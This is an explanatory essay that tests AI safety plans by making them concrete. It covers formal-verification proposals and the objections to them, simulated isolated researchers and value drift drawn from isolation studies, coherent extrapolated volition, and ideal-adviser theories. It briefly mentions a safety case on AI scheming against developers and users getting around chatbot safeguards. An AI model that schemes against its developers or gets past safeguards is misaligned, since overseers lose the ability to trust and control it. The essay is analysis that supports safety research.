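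STPA also needs commands to analyse, so the plan has to be rewritten first. "Simulate the best researchers for ten years and read their report" contains hardly any commands until somebody writes down who can pause the program, edit a mind or open the connection to the outside world.

An argument about a model in general can look complete until somebody has to put the model in a machine that moves around people, so a rewrite can add a character who has to do this and has something to lose. In an August 2026 exercise from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a team of four played RobotCorp, an invented company that wants to put a frontier AI model in its robots. Google DeepMind had published an argument that the risk from scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, was acceptable. The team asked whether RobotCorp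 could rely on that argument in its own safety case, as a manufacturer might rely on a supplier's certificate for a part. RobotCorp might have to add its own safeguards where the argument fell short.

### A full case: "prove the system safe"

"Prove the system safe" is a good test of the method because a mathematical proof seems like the opposite of a vague plan. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They think testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems, since testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

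The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The plan has to produce a number people can trust, such as less than one catastrophe in a million years of operation.

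The words to underline are "prove", "safe" and "system". Dalrymple and colleagues already spell out much of what these words could mean. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 10 is a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Level 8 is a search for failures with a measure of how much it has left uncovered. "Safe" might mean a few handwritten rules, or everything humans could want in any situation, which is the top level for specifications.

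They also give a simple formula for what happens when the world model might be wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about each. The guaranteed minimum probability of safety is 99% after one day, but 2.6% after a year, or 3.65 million decisions. The real probability could be far higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm. But nobody would license a power station on a guarantee of 2.6%, so either the model's chance of error must be much lower than one in a million or the plan must limit the consequences of an error.

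#### Dickson's objection

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, while the threats people worry about are physical. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its guarantee that the program had no internal bugs did not cover parachutes, dust or a defective transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

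Biology is harder still. Dickson thinks that proving a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful would require simulating how a new virus affects a human body over years. The body has about 36 trillion cells, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

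The word "system" also needs to be made physical. Suppose somebody hands over a DNA machine with a valid proof that it is safe. Dickson asks how the buyer would know that the machine on the bench is the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. Checking might mean taking the machine apart, which a user can't do with a chatbot on a distant server. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise states that the quality of this kind of evidence depends partly on the match between the verified model and the real system. This objection comes from the third step of the rewriting, which is to ask where the machine is and who checks it.

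#### The proponents' reply

In a long reply in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who had set out a related plan with the physicist Max Tegmark, agrees that nobody can tell whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful. He suggests that a machine could instead refuse to make any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an organization responsible for safety. Its hardware would detect tampering and delete its cryptographic keys, as some secure chips do. The proof would then have to cover only these mechanisms. Another commenter calls the simulated human body a straw man because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed synthesizers that can't make "certain pathogens", not ones that can't cause harm.

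This answers the objection about simulating bodies, and the smaller claim is much more plausible. But whoever signs the sequences now has the hard job of judging which ones are safe. If a committee approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be correct. The committee faces the same problem as the 42 clerks, with harder material. Older machines are another gap. Omohundro says that anyone can buy an uncontrolled synthesizer for a few thousand dollars, and expects a difficult period before secure designs replace such equipment.

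A commenter called Agustin offers a different defence, arguing that the approach is meant to guarantee a limit on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson replies that an attacker will keep looking for the remaining failures, so a machine that makes a bioweapon 1% of the time is of little use. That is right when the attacker can try the machine a hundred times, but it is less persuasive for one-off accidents, where a proven limit of 1% might be a great improvement.

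Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety plan makes assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated attack, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is the weakest, because an attacker needs to understand only one route well enough to use it, while the verifier's model has to cover all of them.

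#### Bridges as a physical equivalent

Omohundro uses bridges as a comparison. Engineers follow precise design rules, and people cross millions of bridges every day without worrying. A proof checker could confirm that an AI's design follows those rules, so nobody would have to trust the designer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade.

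As another commenter points out, the comparison leaves out the important fact that bridge builders want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still build in a fatal weakness, because the rules are meant for honest engineers. Omohundro accepts that current rules wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers, though someone would still have to specify that class.

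Omohundro also brings up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024, killing six people, after a container ship lost power and struck it. A commenter asks what it would mean to prove that the ship wouldn't lose power. The proof is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Another commenter lists what has to go right: engineers design a safe ship, managers keep the safety features, the shipyard builds it properly, the crew follows the manuals, and nothing unprecedented happens. A proof about the design covers only the engineers' part. Omohundro replies that sensors and tamper-proof records could extend proofs to manufacture and maintenance. That is possible, but proving the ship safe would then require monitoring shipyards and crews around the world.

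The Baltimore exchange is more useful to a reviewer than the general comparison with bridges because it follows one ship through its whole life. It also suggests that proofs are likely to work on components whose designers control the conditions. Another commenter mentions ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers proved part of it correct, assuming that planes respond to its instructions and have no mechanical faults, and used simulations to analyse many of the problems the proof work uncovered.

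#### Progress since 2024

Much of the later work has moved towards the smaller claims. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team developing specialized AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably have the necessary skills anyway. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

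Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, moves £18 million from that cancelled work to tools for modelling and proof. The original thesis aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity. There is a good precedent for starting there. In an American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

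In the past, proving software correct took far more effort as systems grew, and Ammann hopes that AI tools will change that. *Provably Safe AI* describes an early example of how such tools could help with AI itself. Researchers extracted the method that a small neural network had learned for adding numbers, turned it into ordinary code and proved that the code works for all numbers. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help as much with modelling the world or specifying what counts as harm. Ammann similarly expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. If a group of AI agents produces 1,000 verified components a week, somebody has to read 1,000 specifications, so the reviewer-hours have to be calculated again.

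Ammann also lists Dickson's question about the machine on the bench as unfinished work, because an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof describes the system in front of them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives an idea of what securing a real installation takes. It proposes buildings for running AI models, with formal methods for the most critical parts, and judges that existing technology is good enough to build them. Operators would have to accept limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. A company that updates its model every few weeks and serves millions of people over the internet would find those conditions very hard to meet.

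## Worked example: researchers simulated for ten years

Armstrong worried about a plan in which an AI system simulates a group of safety researchers working in isolation for ten years, or predicts what they would conclude, and people outside then act on the answer.

The plan presumably has to produce a sound method for making powerful AI safe. The words to underline are "simulates", "group", "isolation", "conclude" and "act". A reader can't tell from them who belongs to the group, how it reaches a conclusion, or who could stop it.

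### The ten-year house on one page

Armstrong's house is the natural physical equivalent, but its details also need to be specified. In the specification below, only the profession, the isolation, the ten years and the fact that somebody acts on the answer come from the plan. Everything else is a guess that an author can replace.

| Question | Specification |
|---|---|
| Who goes in? | Twelve AI safety researchers. The organizers pick them from volunteers who have lived together for three months. |
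| Where do they live? | One building with twelve bedrooms, one kitchen, computers, and a library that stops on the day the doors close |
| How long do they stay? | Ten years, or 216,000 working hours at 1,800 hours a year each |
| What contact do they have? | No visitors, letters or internet. Staff leave food and medicine in a hatch. |
| How do they settle disputes? | By majority vote. A chair, elected each year, breaks ties. |
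| Who may stop it? | Any resident may leave. A board of three outsiders may end the project if somebody is in danger. |
| What may the staff do to them? | Watch them on camera, and put sedatives or stimulants in their food without telling them |
| What comes out? | One report of up to 100 pages |
| What happens then? | The board carries out the report's main recommendation within a month. |

The row about drugs stands for the simulation operators' power over the researchers' minds. It may seem unfair, but leaving it out would make the house look safer than the plan it represents.

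The step in the last row is the most dangerous. Twelve people who have spoken to nobody else for ten years would decide something that affects everyone, and the board would have a month to notice a mistake. The original plan includes the same step but describes it only as "act on the answer".

If the AI only predicts the group's conclusions, several rows become empty, because nobody lives in the house and so nobody can suffer there or leave. But there is also no record of the ten years to inspect, and the AI would have to work out how twelve people think after a decade together, with no data on any such group.

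### What happens to isolated groups

The closest real cases are much shorter than ten years.

| Group | People | Time in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Biosphere 2, a sealed three-acre greenhouse complex in Arizona | 8 | 2 years |
| Mars-500, a mock spacecraft in Moscow | 6 | 520 days |
| CHAPEA, NASA's mock Mars habitat in Houston | 4 on each of two missions | 378 days each |
| Concordia, a French and Italian station in Antarctica | 12 | 10 months |
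| Three Australian stations in Antarctica | 51, in five winter crews | 6 months |

Of the longer missions, Mars-500 has the best measurements. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of weekly questionnaires about the six men's moods and conflicts. The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 with one another. Two of them made 85% of these reports. One had symptoms of depression in most weeks, though they were usually slight. The other slept badly and had 64% of the crew's lapses on a weekly attention test. Only two of the six got through the mission without distress or disturbed behaviour, but all six stayed to the end even though they were free to leave.

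The friction with mission control would probably also arise in a simulation, because its controllers would have far more power over the people inside. It would probably also be hard to find out how those people really feel. Before the mission, the man who later reported depression had scored lowest on a test of how favourably people present themselves. Some of his crewmates scored much higher and may have kept quiet about their own symptoms.

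More encouragingly, the differences between the men appeared early and lasted, so a trial of a few months might identify people who would cope badly with ten years. Training together may also help. SFINCSS-99, an earlier Moscow study, involved three crews who did not know one another, two of which shared the facility. One person left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. *Living on the edge* mentions a physical fight and sexual harassment in the same study.

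NASA's second CHAPEA mission ended on 31 October 2026. *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that messages took up to 22 minutes each way and that the crew went through a simulated two-week loss of contact. NASA has not said when it will publish results. *Crew emerges from Mars habitat simulation after yearlong test* (Whitt, 2026) reports that the crew found the habitat unusually quiet, had little personal time, and expected psychological challenges to be the hardest part of a real mission. The first crew of four stayed together for all 378 days, the researcher Suzanne Bell told Texas Standard in *Back on 'Earth'*.

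So far, CHAPEA shows that carefully chosen people can finish a year in a simulated Mars habitat, but not that they could do without the outside world. The main lesson for Ellen Ellis, the second crew's medical officer, was that a Mars crew needs a closely integrated team on the ground, which the researchers in the ten-year house don't have.

Antarctic crews show more strain. Sletten, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter*, surveyed people at the three Australian stations every month. Between April and September, the share who reported at least moderate team cohesion fell from 96% to 58%. The share who reported at least moderate personal conflict rose from 30% to 73%, and the share who reported as much conflict over how to work rose from 11% to 54%. About ten more people answered in September than in April, so some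 of the change could come from who replied. Scores for depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly over the winter.

In a comparison of only 31 people, those who had already spent the summer at a station had worse moods in winter than those who had just arrived. Sletten and colleagues therefore think that time on the expedition mattered more than daylight. If they are right, a simulation could provide better lighting and still leave much of the problem in place.

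*Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) reports that loneliness and conflict rose over ten months at Concordia, while cohesion and self-rated performance fell. The French and Italian crew members increasingly kept to their own groups. Although every member had passed psychological screening, people also became more suspicious that others were watching or talking about them, a suspicion that would often be correct for simulated researchers.

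This was a single crew, and Cantisani and colleagues warn that others may develop differently. Basner, Rennie and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*, tracked two other Concordia crews with wearable sensors and also found less cohesion in the second half of the winter. But in SIRIUS-19, a four-month isolation study, a measure of cohesion at work rose from 0.56 to 0.67 while cohesion in leisure time fell from 0.78 to 0.56, according to *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*. A group like that might keep producing research while its members drifted apart socially.

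Biosphere 2 is the most worrying precedent because its crew fell out over the purpose of the project. Within six months the eight members had split into two factions, one wanting to keep to the original plan and the other to pursue more ambitious science. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the factions eventually stopped speaking. Hunger made things worse. The botanist Linda Leigh recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Food Shortage Fed Tension in Biosphere 2* that some members served deliberately uneven portions to see who would take the biggest. But in a documentary featured by Gizmodo, Leigh said the main cause of the split was their different ideas about managing the biosphere.

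A simulation can supply unlimited food, which would prevent the fights over portions but not the split over goals. Safety researchers already disagree about which problems matter. In the ten-year house, a vote of seven to five could commit everyone to one approach for years, and the five who lost couldn't leave for another job.

These studies mostly measured mood, sleep and quarrels, which don't reliably show whether a group has kept its values. They also provide little evidence about whether isolated people do good research. The longest lasted a fifth of the planned time, and every crew knew it would be home within about two years.

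### What a simulation would change

Some of the house's problems would disappear. Simulated people need not get hungry, ill or old, whereas illness and injury have made people leave real missions early. Two members of the Concordia crew left for medical reasons. *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* reports that one of the six people in that 254-day study withdrew after an injury.

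Stopping the body from ageing may not keep the mind flexible, though. A commenter in Armstrong's thread worried less about values drifting than about wrong values becoming fixed, as can happen when people form their views in youth and never revise them. The commenter blamed this partly on the ageing brain and partly on habits of thought, which would keep accumulating in a simulation.

Operators could also correct people's sleep. In Mars-500, two men kept such unusual hours that for a fifth of the mission they were asleep while the others were awake, or the reverse. A simulation could put everybody on the same schedule. But an operator who can cure insomnia by adjusting somebody's brain can also make that person more agreeable before a vote, so Armstrong's worry about open manipulation applies to helpful adjustments too. As a partial remedy, the researchers could approve each kind of adjustment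 in advance and read a log of every use, provided they could trust the log.

Resets are also both useful and risky. If the group splits in its sixth month, the operators could restore it to the fifth and try a different chair. But they could also keep restarting until they got an answer they liked. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of producing a wrong but appealing report. After 50 runs, the chance of at least one such report is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The operators would need to set the number of runs and the grounds for a reset before starting, and to publish the failures along with the successes.

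Leaving is harder to arrange in a simulation than in a house. A resident of the house can go home, but a simulated researcher can't do the same, because the original person still has the job, the flat and the family. A simulated researcher who wants to stop might have to choose between living as software outside the simulation, being paused, and being deleted. Someone who fears deletion may stay and say that all is well, so a lack of resignations would be weaker evidence of the researchers' wellbeing than it was in Mars-500.

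The simulation may also be inaccurate. A small study of Antarctic speech shows how a model can predict the direction of a change correctly but get its size wrong. For *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter* (2019), Harrington, Gubian and colleagues recorded 11 of the 26 people wintering at a British station as they read 28 words, once before they left for Antarctica and four times during their stay. They also built a computer model with one simulated speaker for each person. In each run, these speakers exchanged words 5,000 times and adjusted their pronunciation to what they heard.

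The real winterers began to develop a common accent. Their pronunciations of several vowels became more alike, and they pronounced the vowel in "code" further forward in the mouth. The model predicted the direction of the changes fairly well but greatly exaggerated some of them. It was very crude compared with a simulated brain, so its errors don't show that a brain simulation would make similar ones. But a simulation of ten years could look lifelike from day to day and still greatly overestimate or underestimate how far a group would drift.

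The accent is also a small example of a culture changing within months. It is harmless, and a shared way of talking may even help people cooperate. But a group of safety researchers could converge just as gradually on an assumption that outsiders would question, such as that a certain kind of test is reliable.

### How the risk grows with time

Suppose that each year in isolation brings the same chance p of irreversible value drift, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that drift happens at some point in n years is then

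1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a yearly chance of 2%, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Even a yearly chance of 0.01% leads to a 63% risk over 10,000 years. These rates, like the others in the table, are assumptions, and the isolation studies can't provide real ones.

| Assumed yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
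| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

A plan for ten years and a plan for ten thousand years therefore need very different evidence. To keep the total risk near 1%, the yearly risk must be about one in a thousand for the ten-year plan and one in a million for the longer plan. Nobody could establish the second figure by watching a group for a few years.

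But the yearly chance may not stay constant. Wei Dai asked Armstrong why anyone needs to solve value drift now, since the idealized person could spend the first few years working out how to prevent it. If researchers started with a 2% yearly chance and halved it every year, the total chance of drift would level off at about 4%, even over 10,000 years. If isolation wore them down instead, and the yearly chance rose by one percentage point a year from 2% to 11%, the total after ten years would be 49%.

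Armstrong was sceptical of Dai's suggestion. He had already found problems with such systems that others had not expected, and he thought a group set up before he found them would have failed. He barely trusted himself to do better. The suggestion also relies on the researchers noticing the danger in those first years, before the drift affects how seriously they take it.

### Replies in Armstrong's thread

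Dai thought the social set-up was more urgent than value drift. A person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go crazy, so the planner needs a group, and the group needs rules from the first day. Another commenter proposed asking the simulated people what the planners should have considered. The reply was that somebody first has to decide who takes part, how they interact, how they reach a final answer if they disagree, and when they may change the rules. A bad choice could ruin the group before it could correct the mistake. Biosphere 2's factions formed within six months, which supports this reply.

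Dai also argued that the real world may soon be so alien that it changes people's values anyway. A virtual environment might then be an improvement, and the safest course would be to move there early and reduce the remaining risk from inside. This is a good objection to quoting the 18% on its own, because people outside could drift as well. But the billions of people outside belong to thousands of institutions and don't all change in the same way, whereas twelve people in one building might. Dai may not think a virtual refuge is the best option. A questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum later described Dai's preferred plan as pausing AI development and enhancing human intelligence.

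Another commenter asked what the alternative was, because anyone who refuses to act on ten years of thought has to act after less thought, which is also risky. Some invented figures show when this argument works. Suppose that deciding today has a 40% chance of being disastrous, and that ten years of thought would cut this to 15% if the researchers kept their values. With an 18% chance of drift, and counting every case of drift as a disaster, the plan goes wrong about 30% of the time (1 − 0.82 × 0.85), which is better than deciding today. If the decade of thought cut the chance of a mistake only to 30%, the plan would go wrong about 43% of the time, and deciding today would be slightly better.

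There are other options besides those two. One commenter suggested that humanity could do the thinking itself, over generations, while preventing catastrophes by ordinary means. A planner could also give the simulated group a narrower job. The commenter who asked about the alternative worried more about a copy that had lived a general life for 10,000 years than about one that had worked on a single problem. The exception was a problem in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true), where the commenter would probably want some change in values.

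#### Comparing many runs

The same commenter proposed running several copies from slightly different starting conditions, for periods ranging from a week to 10,000 years. The planner would learn how closely the results agreed before reading any of them. This is a sensible precaution because it prevents a welcome answer from influencing the planner's judgment of whether the runs are consistent.

Using several runs helps more if they fail independently. With five independent ten-year runs, each with an 18% chance of drift, the chance that three or more drift is under 5%. If the drift comes from something they all share, such as an error in the simulator or a persuasive bad argument in the library, all five can drift together and the risk stays at 18%.

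Harrington and colleagues' accent model shows that runs can agree with one another and still be wrong, so looking only at their agreement can make someone too confident. They ran the model 100 times, and in almost every run all four vowels clearly converged. The typical run showed stronger convergence than the real winterers did. For one of the vowels, the last one in "coffee", the real convergence was not statistically significant.

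Agreement is also a poor test for some questions. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, so it doesn't matter how many groups arrive at it. But ten groups of similar people who agree about how to weigh freedom against safety may just have started with similar opinions. Varying the starting conditions "slightly" doesn't fix this. A planner would learn more by recruiting groups that already disagree and seeing which disagreements survive.

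#### A virtual town

The most detailed proposal in the thread is a virtual town. The commenter imagines a team that is one week ahead of developers of unsafe AI but needs about five years to think. An AI copies a pleasant town with running water, food in the shops and a working internet, but no inhabitants except the team. At least thirty people move in, ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. The commenter agrees that thinking for much longer than a human lifespan would be dangerous.

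This is much better than the house. It deals with loneliness by giving people someone to talk to besides colleagues, and it halves the time to five years, which gives a risk of about 10% at the 2% rate assumed earlier. Dai also suspected that a small group would not be enough. But a few hundred people can form factions too, and a planner who brings in families has to decide what happens when a couple separates or a child is born.

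The virtual internet is harder to specify. If it is a fixed copy from the day the town opened, then after five years everything in it is at least five years old. If it keeps producing news, papers and replies to emails, the AI has to write them. The researchers would then get their picture of the outside world, and any outside criticism, from an AI system whose safety they went in to work on.

The commenter accepts that the AI must fill in thousands of details without trying to influence the people, and says that this is not an especially high bar. That may be true for parks and water pipes, but it is much harder for five years of news, since even an honest editor has to choose what to leave out. The planner could avoid the problem by keeping the library fixed and letting it go out of date.

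### Flaws that survive the repairs

A repaired plan might put a hundred people in each of five towns for five years, choose groups that disagree at the outset, test the rules in trials of a few months, and set the policy on resets in advance. Hunger, injury and extreme loneliness would no longer be good objections, and the long wait wouldn't be either, if the computer is fast enough. Drift in a single town would do less damage, because comparison with the other four would reveal it.

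Errors common to all the towns would remain, because the towns share a simulator, operators and a library. A second simulator built by a different team would help, if one existed and neither team had copied the other's methods. The trials would help with quarrels that start in the first months, but would reveal little about changes that take years.

The operators would also keep their power, because somebody must be able to stop a town in an emergency, and that person could threaten to do so at other times. Requiring two independent organizations to approve every intervention would make abuse harder, but it would also delay help when a resident is in trouble. The plan would also have to specify what happens to the hundreds of people in the towns when the five years end.

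The flaw in the last row of the specification is easier to repair for some answers than for others. If the report recommends a way of training AI systems, outsiders can look for errors and try it on a small model before anyone relies on it. They don't need to trust the researchers' values very much, although a subtle flaw could still get past them. If the report concludes that people should want something different from what they want now, outsiders have no comparable test. They could ask the original researchers, who never entered the simulation, whether they endorse the new view. But the simulated researchers would be copies of the originals with five more years of practice at the argument, and would know very well how to persuade them.

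## Plans that rely on idealized reflection

An AI could predict what people would conclude in the five towns, or what wiser people would conclude, without anyone having to go there, be lonely or wait for the answer. But it can only predict the outcome of a process that somebody has described, so the planner still has to specify who does the thinking, what they learn, how they change and when they stop.

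### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, and proposes that a powerful AI should act on humanity's volition wherever people's volitions agree strongly enough.

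Each condition in the definition changes Fred in a different way. If he knew more, he would ask for box B. If he thought faster, he might find an easier way to reach a banana than the ropes and sticks he has in mind. If he were more the person he wished he were, he would no longer want to kill Steve, because that desire comes from hatred and he believes hatred never justifies killing. He would also have grown up further in the company of others, since people change by talking to one another and the AI shouldn't extrapolate someone who decides everything alone. A strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, because agreement isn't decided by majority vote.

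Yudkowsky also describes when to distrust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable a volition is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. Fred would agree with a short-distance volition as soon as he heard the explanation, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

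So the proposal is much more careful than its one-line summary. The key phrase, which Yudkowsky himself flags, is "something complicated". The AI does this with what it knows about Fred's brain and the world to produce Fred's volition. Yudkowsky adds that a programmer could give the same label to a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves.

A reasonable physical equivalent is a relative who decides on treatment for a patient who can't speak. The doctors supply the facts, and the relative, who knows the patient, has to judge what the patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies of such guesses in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. An AI that could read brains should do much better. But the researchers could check the guesses only because the patients in those studies could answer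 for themselves. Fred can confirm that he wants box B, but nobody can confirm what he would want after decades of moral growth, which is what the plan needs an AI to predict.

The phrase "grown up farther together" leaves the most detail unspecified. Fred might grow up further in a village that prizes honour or on a university campus, for five years or five hundred, and he might want different things in each case. Yudkowsky accepts this and counts the variation as spread, so the AI would leave such questions open. If most important questions have a lot of spread, the plan is fairly safe but does little.

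Another safeguard is less secure than it looks. In the first version of the plan, a distant or unpredictable volition could stop the AI from doing something much more easily than it could make the AI act. That rule would probably reassure a reviewer, but Yudkowsky reports later in the same document that he changed his mind within two days. Because rules like this might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, he moved them to a list of features that a pleasant future might have, and would build them into the original design only if they didn't get in the way. He left both versions in the text and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

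Yudkowsky defends the design as only a starting point, meant to find out from humanity what should replace it, so the programmers don't have to get everything right. But they still have to get the starting point right enough, and he grants that different acceptable starting points might lead to different final answers.

### Philosophers and the fully informed adviser

Moral philosophers had already tried to define what is good for a person by asking what a better-informed version of that person would want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so a version of him who knew this would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Philosophers call theories that generalize from such cases ideal-adviser or full-information theories.

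In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how the adviser would get the information. Lonnie's adviser needs only a fact or two, but an adviser who has to compare whole lives must know what each is like to live. Sobel argues that a written report can't convey this, so the adviser has to experience the lives. If the adviser lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. For example, someone who has already lived in a city can't find out what it is like to grow up Amish and know nothing else. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But then one mind has to hold a huge number of lives, each with its own view of what matters, and it is unclear why anyone should trust a person in that condition. The adviser might even see an ordinary human life as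 we would see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A shy person and a bold one learn different things from the same year in politics. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life would need a very different character from the person seeking advice. That person could fairly ask why the adviser's preferences should count.

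Sobel and Rosati did much the same as someone who rewrites a safety plan. They took the phrase "fully informed" and asked who learns what, in what order, and what they remember afterwards. They found serious problems without using a physical equivalent, such as a house, which suggests that asking these questions matters more than imagining one.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson defend plans like Yudkowsky's against these objections in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). A planner only needs useful evidence about what to do, which an imperfect source can provide, whereas a philosopher who says that a person's good *consists in* what the adviser would want needs a coherent adviser. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a kind of parliament, borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each adviser knows one life well and negotiates with the others, so nobody has to hold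 every life in mind. The planner still has to decide how many seats each kind of life gets and what happens if the members can't agree.

Lonnie's case supports a more modest defence. People often rely on imperfect versions of ideal advice. For example, somebody who has lived in two cities can often give good advice about which to choose, even though the order of the moves affected their opinion. Sobel's problems grow with the amount the adviser has to learn, so they don't count against an AI that infers what Lonnie would want if he knew he was dehydrated, but they are a good reason to doubt one that infers what kind of civilization he would want if he knew everything.

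### A chain of improvements nobody wanted

Changes to a person's values may have a terrible result even if each change looks good to the person who makes it. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's plan, Armstrong imagines a series of selves, each of whom chooses the values of the next.

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans, and kinder to animals.
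3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to favour humans, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too vague and includes everything alive.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses make "alive" vague too, and decides to value all worthwhile things, including art.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that anything can be beautiful to the right beholder, and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to wipe out all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

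Armstrong doesn't think this is bound to happen, but he might trust the person he wants to be to act well without trusting that person to choose the right person to become next, especially after several steps. He also gives Armstrong 7 no credit for having started out as him, since torture could also change his values step by step. He wants his present values to take priority in a large conflict.

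Several replies criticize the chain. One commenter notices that "value all worthwhile things" is circular, and expects a more intelligent Armstrong 5 to notice too. Another compares Armstrong 1 to an 18th-century man who opposes rights for black people because the same argument would lead to rights for women. The man correctly sees where the argument leads, but that doesn't refute it. Someone who rejected every chain that led to a shocking conclusion would have rejected a lot of moral progress.

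Others try to repair the procedure. The AI could refuse any change whose eventual consequences the person would reject today, but one commenter concedes that a committed racist would then never come to hold better values. Limiting the chain to two or three steps might be a compromise. Another proposal is to let the first and last Armstrongs argue, and accept the last one's values only if the first is convinced. Someone then asks how the AI would distinguish an argument from hypnosis or manipulation.

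Yudkowsky's plan already had a partial answer. Armstrong 7 is far from Armstrong 1, so under the original rule he could perhaps have vetoed something but could hardly have ordered the destruction of life. The rest of humanity would also have disagreed. However, Yudkowsky later made the rule that gives this protection optional.

A charity can drift in the same way without AI. Suppose a donor leaves money for retired racehorses. The trustees vote to help all horses, then all farm animals, then the land the animals live on, and eventually sell the stables to plant a forest. Each vote may be sensible. A donor who foresaw this would probably name a few purposes that the trustees can't change without outside permission. Someone designing an idealization plan could do the same, but would have to choose which purposes to protect and which outsiders could approve changes.

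### One person with unlimited time

Yudkowsky's proposal is a form of indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to replace the "something complicated" with mathematics.

The definition first uses recorded data about one real person to pick out a mathematical model of that person's mind. It then places this model in an imaginary environment with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as it needs. Eventually the imagined person writes down a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The AI's goal is to make the real world score as highly as possible under that rule.

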